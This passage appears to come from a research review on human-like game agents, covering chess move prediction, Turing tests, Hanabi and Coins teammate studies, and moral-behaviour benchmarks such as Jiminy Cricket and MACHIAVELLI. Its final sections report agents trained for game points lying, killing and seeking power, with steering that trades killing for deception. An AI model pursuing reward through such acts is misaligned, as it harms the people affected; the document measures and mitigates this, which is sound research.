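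A plateau is only indirect evidence of a ceiling, because a model with more information might still improve. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gain for weaker players. Kumar S reports a gain of 5.2 points from adding the last 20 moves and another 2.4 from adding the type of game and the time left on the clock. The gains differ in size between models, but some choices that look random from the board alone are predictable with this extra information.

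A 60/40 split between capturing and retreating might arise because 60% of players always capture and 40% always retreat. A model given each player's identity could then predict every choice correctly. The ceiling on a model's prediction accuracy therefore depends on its inputs.

### Playing at a given strength

A bot that imitates players of a certain rating should also win about as often as they do. Zhang and colleagues tested this in online games. They grouped human opponents into 200-point rating bands and estimated the bot's rating from its results against each band. The difference between that rating and the opponents' average is the skill calibration error. A bot that adapts perfectly to its opponents would score 50% against every band and have an error of zero.

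The average error was 146 points for Maia and 127 for the basic version of Allie. Both were far too weak against the best players, and Allie performed at only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. The researchers then had Allie search possible continuations before moving, with more search in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. Allie's average error fell to 49 points, and its performance against the 2500-rated players rose to 2528.

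Search raised move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. An average over all moves can easily fail to reflect the moves that decide a game. If a bot gives away its queen once in 40 moves, that move lowers its accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but the bot will probably lose the game.

To help a player improve, the model's predictions should also change sensibly from one rating to the next. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with skill in about 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for the separate Maia models. The separate models might predict that players at one level will solve a problem and players at the next level will fail it.

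### One person's style

Most of these models predict a typical player of a given rating, but researchers have also fitted models to individuals. According to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on human-like chess programs, a team led by McIlroy-Young did this in 2022 by training Maia further on one player's games at a time. Accuracy on that player's moves rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. The method needed at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 the general model was often better. A later method, Maia4All, works with about 20 games. According to Monroe and colleagues, it uses prototype players to make a first estimate of a new player's style.

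In a game of 40 moves, a gain of 4 to 5 percentage points means about two more correct predictions. This is a useful improvement for a model, but an opponent would have to notice those two moves to recognise the player from them.

Programs are much better placed than people to identify a player from their games. In 2021, McIlroy-Young and others trained a network to turn a person's games into a numerical profile, which can be used to identify the same person in other games. Monroe and colleagues say this works reliably from just a few games.

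A program can combine many clues that are each too weak for an opponent to notice. Suppose one player trades queens 55% of the time when the chance arises and another does so 45% of the time. Someone trying to tell them apart from ten such decisions will be right only 62% of the time, even with perfect record-keeping. Accuracy rises to 84% with 100 decisions and 99.9% with 1,000. If a game contains ten of these decisions, an opponent who plays only one game can do no better than 62% from this clue. High accuracy in identifying players is therefore evidence that they have consistent styles, but not that opponents notice those styles.

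Whether players would want an opponent that copies an individual's style depends on why they are playing. A player preparing for a match would want a copy of a particular rival, including the rival's bad habits. Someone who wants a quick game after work may care only that the opponent is about as strong and doesn't take too long. The best evidence on whether players would notice the copying comes from the Fire Emblem experiment, where players recognised their own retreating tactics in the opponent, though retreating is a broad habit.

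### Allie's online games

Zhang and colleagues trained Allie to imitate human moves and to predict how long a person would think and when they would resign. Over several weeks, four versions of Allie and one of Maia played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

In recorded games, Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the players' actual times at 0.697, accounting for about half of the variation. The predictions tended to be too short, probably because people play most blitz moves in under five seconds and the model's predictions lean towards typical times. Several opponents complained that Allie took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable, and one found it strange that it took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a planned sequence.

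The researchers counted Allie as resigning if it gave resignation a higher probability than any legal move and rated its position as nearly hopeless. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on. If the false resignations were spread evenly over a 40-move game, Allie would resign too early in about 4% of games. They probably cluster in lost positions, where they would matter less. One opponent said that Allie resigned "at the exact time a human would", while another had never managed to make it resign.

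After each game, the researchers invited players to complete a survey. Of those who had played Allie, 28.9% strongly agreed that it was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The difference in enjoyment was larger, with 38.6% strongly agreeing that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. Zhang and colleagues do not say in the text how many people answered. The difference in human-likeness would need about 900 answers per bot to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the difference in enjoyment would need about 140.

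All the players knew they were facing a bot, which may have made them look for faults. One strong player criticised Allie for trading pieces when it was behind, but added that they would not have suspected anything in a normal game.

### A Turing test in chess

In *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024), 24 participants each played eight blitz games and judged after each one whether the opponent was a human or an engine. They faced each of four opponents twice: a human player, the version of Maia trained on players rated around 1100, a weakened Stockfish and Stockfish at full strength. Every game started from a different balanced position at move ten, so neither side could rely on memorised openings.

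| Opponent | Games in which participants judged it human, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Human | 34 |
| Maia | 33 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 |

Participants took Maia for a human almost as often as they did the real human. This is good evidence that Maia is more convincing than a weakened engine, but 48 games per opponent are too few to show that it is equivalent to a person. If the games were independent, the 90% interval for the difference between the two rates would run from about −13 to 17 percentage points. Maia would therefore fail the equivalence test described for the navigation studies if the margin were 10 points.

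The opponents' strength may also have influenced the answers. The participants' average rating was 1564. The human opponent was rated 1136, and Maia played at a similar level. Participants mostly beat these two and lost more often to the two versions of Stockfish. Participants who called every weak opponent human and every strong one an engine would have produced much the same table. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using opponents of similar strength in future.

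The participants' remarks suggest that they also judged the moves themselves. While thinking aloud, they used words such as "strange" and "odd" more often against the weakened Stockfish than against any other opponent. This engine plays mostly strong moves with occasional bad ones, and the bad ones often don't look like a person's mistakes. But while some participants took mistakes as proof that they were playing a human, others thought that a simple mistake by the human opponent came from a low-level engine.

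Higher-rated participants were more likely to judge Maia human, though the correlation of 0.38 fell just short of statistical significance. Eisma and colleagues suggest that strong players recognised Maia's moves as human-like but didn't realise that an engine could play that way. If so, they should also have been more likely to recognise the real human, but that correlation was −0.12. With only 24 participants, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

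Allie was built to imitate how long people take to move, but the test excluded this behaviour by making every opponent take about ten seconds per move. Without the delay, instant replies would have revealed which opponents were engines. Before the games, participants had said that use of time was one way to recognise an engine, so Maia might have been less convincing at its natural speed.

### Prediction, human-likeness and enjoyment

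Two studies measured both how well a pair of models predicted human moves and how people responded to them as opponents:

| Comparison | Moves matched | Response from players |
|---|---|---|
| Allie and Maia | 55.7% and 51.6% | Strongly agreed it was human-like: 28.9% and 24.8% |
| Allie and Maia | 55.7% and 51.6% | Strongly agreed it was enjoyable: 38.6% and 27.5% |
| Maia-2 and Maia | 53.3% and 51.4% | Asked for a rematch: 41.2% and 40.3% |

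To measure the rematch rates, Tang and colleagues randomly assigned people who challenged their bots on Lichess to play Maia or Maia-2. Rematch rates measure revealed preference, and random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the groups of players explain the gap. But the gap is only 0.9 percentage points, and showing that it is more than chance would take about 23,000 games with each bot. Tang and colleagues mainly claim that better prediction did not reduce people's interest in playing, which is a reasonable reading.

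Allie predicted human moves better than Maia and did better on all three responses, but these comparisons don't establish that better prediction was the reason. Allie also differed from Maia in its thinking times and resignations, and with search it was a more even match for its opponents. Any of these differences could explain why the gap in enjoyment was more than twice the gap in human-likeness. The Turing test's questionnaire had no question about enjoyment, so its results can't settle this.

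Players of Allie repeatedly complained of blunders late in the game, although the model predicted moves in recorded games most accurately towards the end. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing they faced a bot may have influenced the players' views. Both findings could also be correct. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that human moves are easier to predict when one move is clearly best, and this may be common near the end of a game. If a bot matched a person on 19 obvious moves and then gave away a rook, its accuracy would be 95%, but its opponent would still remember the blunder.

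## Playing with and against the agent: what players say they prefer

A teammate's mistakes and odd habits matter even more than a chess opponent's, because a player has to plan around them. Some researchers have therefore asked people what they thought of an agent after playing with it, or offered them another round with it.

### Score and preference in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build five piles, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The score is the sum of the top cards, so the maximum is 25. A player can hint by pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are scarce, so experienced players infer more from them than the colour or number alone.

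Agents that practise only with copies of themselves tend to develop conventions that nobody else can follow. Other-Play is a training method meant to prevent this. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports an experiment that measured only the score, in which people averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) also asked people for their opinions. Each of 29 adults played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The researchers varied which agent came first and did not tell participants which one they were playing with. Participants rated 12 statements after every game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

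The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). In the final comparison, however, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, which covered overall preference, trust, reliability, skill and mutual understanding. They were divided on the eighth, which covered mental workload. Some players' comments suggest that they had given up on cooperating with Other-Play and so had little left to think about, which may explain the split. Low workload in these answers was therefore not a reliable sign of a comfortable partnership.

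The p-value doesn't prove that the two agents scored equally well, and differences between decks added luck to the scores. Individual players show more clearly that preference can diverge from score. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

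Novices rated the two agents similarly after their games, so MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* overstates the result when it reports that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent, Other-Play. The 19 participants with more experience rated Other-Play more than a standard deviation worse than the novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. For example, some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, which a person would work out only after watching the agent for a long time.

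A follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), looked for measures that predict such preferences without human players. The researchers had a wide range of Hanabi agents play with each other in every combination, calculated metrics from the games, and then chose some of the agents for an experiment with 241 people. The human–AI team's final score predicted preferences less well than the diversity of the agent's actions, its "strategic dominance" and its ability to work with other agents. One of the agents in the experiment made random legal moves. Any sensible metric should separate that agent from the rest, so a developer would also need to know how well the metrics rank the competent ones.

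### Warmth, competence and the choice of a partner

Unlike Hanabi partners, who share one goal, players of Coins can gain at each other's expense. Two players of different colours walk around a small room and pick up coins of either colour. Each coin gives its collector one point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses two points. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used this game to test the idea from social psychology that people quickly judge a stranger's warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on those intentions).

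The researchers varied both qualities. To vary warmth, they trained agents to maximise

utility = own reward × cos θ + other player's reward × sin θ.

With θ = 0°, the agent is rewarded only for its own points and takes any coin. With θ = 45°, its reward gives both players' points equal weight. A coin of the other player's colour is then worth 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71, so the agent learns to leave it. To vary competence, the researchers replaced half of some agents' moves with random ones. The four resulting agents were either selfish or prosocial, and either steady or "trembling".

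In the first study, 101 people each played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent. After each round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. After every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. Prosocial agents averaged 2.52 for warmth and selfish ones 0.75, on a five-point scale that apparently starts at 0. Steady agents averaged 2.53 for competence and trembling ones 2.00.

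The second study repeated the first with 99 people and two points added to every payoff, so that nobody could lose points. The third used the same payoffs but measured revealed preference instead of stated preference. Each of 301 people played one round with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone.

| Study | Preference measured | Odds ratio, warmth | Odds ratio, competence | AIC, score | AIC, warmth and competence |
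|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated, losses possible | 2.23 | 0.78 | 1697 | 1611 |
| 2 | Stated, no losses | 2.63 | 0.81 | 2049 | 1510 |
| 3 | Play again or alone | 2.10 | no significant effect | 391 | 356 |

An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of preferring an agent change with each extra point on a rating scale. In the third study, if a player were equally likely to keep a partner or play alone, rating the partner one point warmer would raise the odds of keeping it from 1 to 2.10, and the probability from 50% to 68%. The AIC measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra predictors. Within a study, a lower AIC is better. In all three studies, ratings of warmth and competence predicted preferences better than either the player's score or which agents the player had met.

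Score still mattered. In the first study, each additional point multiplied the odds by 1.12, so a ten-point lead would multiply them by about 3.1. When McKee and colleagues standardised the predictors and entered them together, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 3.02 for warmth, 2.13 for score and 0.85 for competence.

The negative effect of competence surprised the researchers, who left its cause to future work. One possible reason is that a skilful rival reaches more of the coins first. Players preferred the trembling selfish agent to the steady selfish one, which fits this explanation.

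Two features of the design probably favoured warmth over score. The screen listed the three latest coins collected but never a running total, so players knew only roughly how well they had done with each partner. Players also rated an agent's warmth and stated their preference within minutes of each other. Someone who liked an agent for any reason might have called it warm, so the odds ratios may overstate the effect of warmth itself. The experiment does show that making an agent prosocial changes what players prefer, because the researchers controlled that feature and randomised the order of play, but prosocial agents also leave players more points, which may explain part of the change.

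The choice in the third study is harder to attribute to politeness, because it had consequences for participants. However, it measured whether they wanted this partner or none, not which of two partners they preferred. Money may also have influenced the choice, since participants earned a bonus for points and, under the altered payoffs, gained two points when a partner collected a coin of its own colour. Some may have kept a prosocial agent for the money, although score was the weakest predictor of their choices.

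### Teammates trained for positive human gain

Players can also want more from a match than victory or pleasant company. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. Asked what they wanted to achieve, players could each vote for up to five goals from a list of eight or add others. A high MVP score, the game's rating of individual performance, received more votes than winning. The other popular goals were taking part in more of the team's fights, having more highlight moments and collecting more resources.

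Gao and colleagues started with Wukong, an agent trained to win. When they simply added the player's progress towards these goals to its reward, the agent followed the player around for the whole match in simulation, and its win rate fell sharply. They attribute this to the agent earning reward for things the player would have achieved without help.

Their solution is to reward only the agent's contribution. They first had Wukong play alongside a program that imitates strong human players, and trained a network to estimate how much progress the "human" would make from any situation. This is the baseline. They then trained the agent further, and calculated its gain as the human's actual progress minus the baseline. A second network estimated the average gain of helpful actions, meaning those with a gain above zero. The agent learned from

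advantage for winning + 2 × (gain − average positive gain).

Suppose that a player would make 5 points of progress with the original agent, and that helpful actions gain 3 points on average:

| What the agent does | Player's progress | Gain | Gain minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts the player into a fight | 9 | 4 | +1 |
| Stays away | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Takes a monster the player was hunting | 3 | −2 | −5 |

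Staying away now counts against the agent, even though the player makes progress. The first part of the formula preserves the incentive to win. For half of the training, the agent played in teams without a simulated human to keep its original skills.

In the test with people, 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% each played 20 matches, teaming up with four copies of either Wukong or the new agent. After every match, they rated how reasonable the agent's behaviour was, how much it enhanced their ability to reach their own goals, their gaming experience, and their overall preference for these teammates, each on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect").

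| Average rating | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, new agent | Top 1%, Wukong | New agent, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable behaviour | 2.03 | 3.60 | 2.81 | 4.06 |
| Help with own goals | 2.10 | 3.50 | 2.94 | 4.14 |
| Gaming experience | 2.40 | 4.01 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Overall preference | 2.65 | 3.95 | 3.06 | 4.19 |

The new agent raised every rating by more than a point at both skill levels, with larger gains among the weaker players. Their average MVP score rose from 7.44 to 9.1, above the 8.86 that the top 1% reached with Wukong.

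The win rate fell from 52% to 46.7% for the top 1% of players and from 34% to 30% for the others. These percentages are consistent with 150 matches with each agent at each level. If that was the number, the combined drop is 4.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 4, so the matches with people alone can't rule out chance. But the researchers also found a small drop over 10,000 simulated games per agent, which makes a real drop likely. Players were apparently willing to win less often, even though each win earned them an extra $2.

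The ratings may exaggerate the benefit. Gao and colleagues concealed which agent was playing, but the consent form told participants that their agent teammates would help them with their individual goals, and another screen explained those goals. Players therefore already had a reason to mark down teammates who ignored the goals.

### An opponent that copies the player

In the Fire Emblem experiment, the agent was an opponent rather than a teammate. Smid and colleagues compared their standard opponent with Mirror Mode, the version trained on recorded play. In Mirror Mode, six participants faced an opponent trained on their own moves, and a control group of six faced one trained on somebody else's. Everyone played five rounds of the standard game in the first session and Mirror Mode in the second. After each session, they answered nine questions worth up to 45 points in total.

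They gave Mirror Mode higher ratings for how well the enemy adapted and how far they could adjust their own play, but found it less challenging. Total satisfaction rose from 34.0 to 37.3 among those who faced their own style (p = 0.26) and from 35.7 to 38.7 in the control group (p = 0.11). Across all 12 players, the average rise was 3.2 points (p ≈ 0.05), which is suggestive at best because the modes also differed in other ways.

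There was no detectable difference between players whose opponent copied their own style and those whose opponent copied someone else's (p = 0.92). Smid and colleagues infer that the choice of recordings has little influence on the experience. But with six people per group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 7 points, wide enough to include a strong liking for one's own style or a strong dislike of it. The control group found the enemy's tactics less predictable, possibly because people can anticipate their own habits.

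### An opponent directed by a language model

An agent can win most of the votes for most human-like without being rated highly for human-likeness. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, participants played in teams of two, fighting for control of a zone. The agent with the language-model planner received nine of the 15 votes (60%) for most human-like, but its average human-likeness rating was only 2.8 out of 5, and no agent averaged above the neutral value of 3.

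The votes do not clearly separate the top two agents. The agent with the planner received nine votes and the agent trained only by reinforcement learning received five. If 14 people chose by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur 42% of the time. The question also asked which team felt most like *competent* human players, so some participants may have voted for the planner agent because it was the strongest against people. One participant who chose the reinforcement-learning agent began the explanation with "They were better."

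Participants also interpreted the same behaviour in opposite ways. One cited random jumping as a sign of a human, while another thought erratic jumping showed that the agents were AI. One player found the agent with the planner more human because it collected health packs when injured, but players cited the same habit in the scripted agent as evidence of a fixed rule, because it happened every time. A metric that counted jumps or health packs could not predict these judgements unless it also captured when and how regularly the agent jumped or collected the packs.

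### Sample size, order and novelty

The Mirror Mode and team-combat studies could detect only large differences. If 12 people each rate two agents, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between the ratings only when it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two ratings. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability takes about 34 people.

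Adding players improves the precision of an agent's average rating more than adding matches per player does, because ratings from the same player tend to be similar. If half of the variation in ratings comes from differences between players, 150 ratings, ten from each of 15 players, give an average only about as precise as 27 independent ratings would. Gao and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals over games, as if every rating were independent. Siu and colleagues, like McKee and colleagues, instead used statistical models that allow for differences between participants.

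The order in which people play can affect which agent they seem to prefer. Hanabi scores rose from the first set of games to the second, presumably because people were learning. If everyone had played with SmartBot second, this could have made it look like the better partner. In the Mirror Mode study, everyone did play the standard game first, so practice or a better mood could explain the higher ratings on the second day.

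Counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each version, separates the two effects. Suppose people who begin with the standard game rate Mirror Mode 5 points higher, while those who begin with Mirror Mode rate it 1 point lower. If playing second adds the same amount to either version, Mirror Mode's true advantage is 2 points and playing second adds 3. Smid and colleagues could not simply reverse the order, because they needed recordings to train the opponent. They could have collected the recordings in an extra session without ratings, then let players try both modes in random order.

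Counterbalancing cannot remove every effect of earlier games. An ordinary agent may seem kind after a hostile one, and the size of the contrast may depend on which comes first. The third Coins study avoided this by giving each participant only one agent, which required three times as many people.

The effect of novelty is harder to account for in a single session. The Coins studies lasted between 6 and 23 minutes on average, and Hanabi players played three games with each agent. An unusual opponent may be interesting for five rounds but tiresome after fifty, while an odd teammate may become easier to understand over time. Researchers could test this by inviting players back over several weeks and recording their ratings and whether they return.

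### Winning, and what players believe about the agent

People tend to enjoy winning and may give the agent credit for it. Suppose that players rate any teammate 4 after a win and 2 after a loss. A teammate that wins 70% of its matches will average 3.4, and one that wins 40% will average 2.8, even though players rate both by the same rule. Mirror Mode has a related problem, since players may have liked the new opponent because it was easier to beat.

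Researchers can reduce this influence by adjusting the opposition so that both agents produce the same win rate, by reporting ratings separately for wins and losses, or by adding the score to a statistical model, as McKee and colleagues did. But a teammate that helps people win is better for that reason, and a player's overall preference should reflect it. A developer therefore needs the unadjusted preference to decide which agent to release, and the adjusted one to find out whether players also care how it plays.

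In Honor of Kings, players gave higher ratings to the agent with the lower win rate, so winning can't explain their preference. Personal success might explain it, since their MVP scores went up. In Hanabi, players' ratings of how well the game had gone correlated at only 0.28 with the team's score, and their ratings of the agent's own performance did not correlate significantly with the score.

Ratings may also depend on whether players think they are dealing with a machine. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* suggests that participants gave low human-likeness ratings because they knew their opponents were AI. We can't tell how low a rating of 2.8 is without a human opponent for comparison, since even real people got low ratings at the BotPrize.

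*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 94 people played six rounds of Hanabi: two with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Readers can judge the ratings of the agents against those of the human partner.

To measure how players' beliefs about their partner affect their ratings, researchers could randomly tell players that the partner is a person or a program, and give each group both kinds of partner. A difference in ratings between the groups would then show the effect of the label. This requires deceiving some players. Researchers could avoid the deception by saying that the partner may be either, then asking at the end which each player thought it was. But beliefs would no longer be randomly assigned, because someone who enjoyed the game might conclude from this that the partner was human.

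### Do players want human-like agents?

The team-combat study offers the most direct evidence that players enjoy human-like agents more, since the agent with the highest average rating for human-likeness also had the highest for enjoyment. However, that agent was also rated highest for skill and coordination, which could have made it more fun. In chess, Allie's lead over Maia in human-likeness and enjoyment is open to the same doubt.

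SmartBot follows common human conventions in Hanabi, so an experienced partner can understand its hints. Its success suggests that players value this trait, which is a good reason to build teammates that communicate as people do. But it isn't evidence that players also want a teammate to forget hints or hesitate like a person.

The Coins experiments give some reason to doubt that players want human-like partners in general. Players valued restraint in the agents but did not always show it themselves, and some admitted to taking coins from the prosocial agents and feeling guilty about it. An agent that imitated these players would sometimes have taken coins too, and would probably have seemed less warm. Players also preferred a selfish agent that moved at random half the time to one that moved purposefully. Nobody rated how human-like the agents were, but random movement seems unlikely to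 have made an agent more human-like.

Ratings from Honor of Kings provide evidence against players wanting human-like teammates. For gaming experience and overall preference, Gao and colleagues defined 3 as "close to teaming up with human teammates". The new agent averaged about 4 on both questions at both levels, so players apparently found it better than their usual human teammates. However, they were comparing it with memories of those teammates, and the instructions had encouraged them to expect help. The result is still plausible because human teammates want high MVP scores and monsters of their own, whereas four agents can all give way to one player.

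None of these experiments changed human-likeness while keeping skill and helpfulness the same. The hybrid and reward-shaping agents from the navigation studies would suit such a test because they were equally fast but not equally easy to recognise. Researchers could give players a companion that moves like one of these agents, switch to the other after a few rounds, and then ask players which one they want to keep.

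## Text games scored for moral behaviour

Text adventures let an agent wrong others in many more ways than the Coins experiments, where it could only take its partner's coins. The game describes a scene, and the player types a command or picks an action from a list. Researchers can label in advance the acts that harm or deceive someone. A program can then add up the labels on an agent's actions, which gives a behavioural metric of value preferences.

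### How Jiminy Cricket labels harm

The Jiminy Cricket benchmark consists of 25 adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*). Student members of the research team learned the language the games were written in and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code. The team added 3,712 labels to the code rather than to transcripts of play, so the labels can cover acts that no player has yet tried.

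Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player's own character or others, and its degree from 1 to 3. Among bad acts towards others, killing a person has degree 3, theft and injury have degree 2, and lying, trespassing and eavesdropping have degree 1. A failed attempt counts one degree less, with a minimum of 1. In the circus mystery Ballyhoo, for example, an agent that tries and fails to take a blind guard's glasses gets degree 1 for attempted theft.

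The students labelled an act if it is morally relevant according to legal thought, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism. The labels are *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them, so breaking into a house counts as bad even if the character does it to save someone inside.

### Two checks on the labels

Hendrycks's team had two annotators independently label 42 scenes. They always agreed on whether an act was good or bad and whom it affected, and they agreed on how good or bad it was 95% of the time.

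In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) chose 210 labelled situations at random and showed each one, with the 15 turns before it, to five trained Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers considered 81% of the situations morally relevant. They agreed with the original label on whether a situation was good or bad 67% of the time, on both that and who was affected 50% of the time, and on all three parts of the label only 24% of the time.

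Pairs of workers agreed on whether an act was good or bad 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.30. These figures imply that the workers would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance, presumably because most of the acts were bad. Ammanabrolu and colleagues concluded that the finer labels were too noisy and used only the good and bad labels in their own scores.

Both groups used the same definitions, but the workers saw each act as part of a story. The first check shows that trained annotators can apply the rules consistently, while the second, with the workers, is better evidence of what people think of an act in context. A worker who approves of a burglary because it saves a life will disagree with the label despite understanding the definitions.

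### MACHIAVELLI's categories

MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023) is much larger, with 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels answer fixed questions about each scene, and *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists these questions in full. Thirteen cover ethical violations, such as lying, killing, stealing, spying and breaking a promise. Four more measure power through physical impact, money, social influence and effects on well-being. Another measure, disutility, counts the scenes in which the player's actions make other characters worse off.

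An agent can get a high power score without doing anything wrong. An agent that becomes mayor gains influence over people's lives whether it then builds a hospital or robs the treasury, so evaluators need the violation labels to tell the two cases apart.

Pan's team used a language model to label the scenes, so it matters how well the labels agree with people's judgements. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the labels they used as a combination of experts' annotations, and elsewhere mention crowdworkers, but they give no agreement figure. A single overall agreement percentage would not be enough, because some acts are very rare. In their data, killing had nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones, so a labeller who never marked a killing would be right about 99.5% of the time. A useful check would report, for each kind of act, what share of real cases the model finds and what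 share of its positive labels are correct.

### From single labels to a total

Jiminy Cricket's main harm score is the sum of the degrees of all bad acts towards others in one playthrough, averaged over playthroughs and games. MACHIAVELLI instead counts the scenes that contain a violation and compares the count with that of an agent that chooses at random:

score = 100 × (agent's scenes with a violation) / (random agent's scenes with a violation).

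Here are three invented agents in a game where the random agent averages 15 such scenes:

| Agent | Lies | Killings | Scenes with a violation | Score, random agent = 100 | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 12 | 80 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 27 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 12 | 80 | 20 |

Agent A lies but never hurts anybody, yet it ties with C on the MACHIAVELLI score and with B on the sum of degrees. B has by far the best MACHIAVELLI score of the three, although it kills four people. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that users can choose other weights, and might count murder 100 times as heavily as theft. If a killing counted 100 and a lie 1, the totals would be 12 for A, 400 for B and 408 for C.

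The choice of weights can also affect the ranking of real agents. Hendrycks and colleagues steered one agent with a model of commonsense morality and another with a model that estimates how pleasant a situation is. The second agent had a higher total harm score (2.44 against 1.90) but committed fewer acts of degree 3 (0.040 against 0.054). If the degree 3 figures are acts per playthrough, the second agent would have the lower harm score if the weight of a degree 3 act were raised from 3 to more than about 42.

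An agent's total harm score also rises with the number of scenes it sees. Human experts who completed the Infocom games averaged 14.12, compared with 1.90 for an agent whose average completion was under 4%. Hendrycks's team therefore also divides harm by the percentage completed, which gives 0.14 for the experts and 0.52 for the agent. But this percentage is based only on the points still available from the starting position, so the result depends on where play starts. The experts score 0.23 from the beginning and 0.06 from four fifths of the way through, although they follow the same route.

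Scoring against a random agent causes other problems. If the random agent trespasses only once in ten playthroughs, an agent that trespasses once per playthrough scores 1,000, and a few such games can dominate an average. In ten MACHIAVELLI games, an agent trained only for points averaged 197 for trespassing, with a standard deviation of 325 between games. A score of 100 matches random play, which is not morally neutral. In a war story where most options are violent, an agent that scores 80 may kill more people than one that scores 150 in a comedy.

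### Game reward and harm

Many games reward bad behaviour. In expert playthroughs of the Infocom games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral. One game awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard, while another gives none for helping an old man.

In the original MACHIAVELLI experiments, as *AI Deception* (2023) summarises them, agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails achieved the most and behaved worst, and GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off. Mujtaba and colleagues later compared several agents on ten of the games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the random agent's power and violations are set to 100:

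| Agent | Points | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2, told to score points | 12.8 | 101 | 104 |
| Llama 2, told to be good | 12.4 | 99 | 97 |

The artificial conscience is a language model that predicts harm. During training, it lowers the value of any action whose predicted harm is too high. The agent trained this way kept 93% of the points, while its violations fell from 62% above the random agent's level to 6% above it. Most of the extra violations were therefore not needed to score points. The two Llama agents did little better than random play, but they used a small model from 2023, so their results are poor evidence about current language models.

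In Jiminy Cricket, a similar conscience cut the harm score by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90 (the paper's text gives 64%), while completion hardly changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues found that pushing an agent towards bad behaviour could also make it less successful. Their agent GALAD, which had learned from recorded play to propose mostly acceptable actions, reached 3.76% completion with a harm score of 1.26. A version trained to prefer unacceptable actions reached 3.49%, with a harm score of 2.20. But all these agents earned only a few per cent of the available points, so the results can't show how much good behaviour would lower the score of an agent capable of finishing the games.

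### Steering a trained agent

A developer may want to change an agent's behaviour without training it again. Mujtaba and colleagues do this by test-time policy shaping, which adjusts the agent's choices while it plays. They trained a classifier for each kind of act to predict, from the text of a scene, which actions would involve it. The final probability of an action is

P(action) = (1 − α) × P(trained agent) + α × P(classifier).

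With α = 0, the trained agent decides alone, and with α = 1 only the classifier does. Suppose a guard blocks a door, and a developer steers the agent away from killing with α = 0.5:

| Action | Trained agent | Classifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Lie to the guard | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.345 |
| Walk away | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.295 |

The chance of killing falls by almost half, but the chance of lying rises, because the classifier for killing does not flag lies. The researchers found the same pattern in the games, where killing and physical harm correlated negatively with deception and spying. They suggest that scenes often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one.

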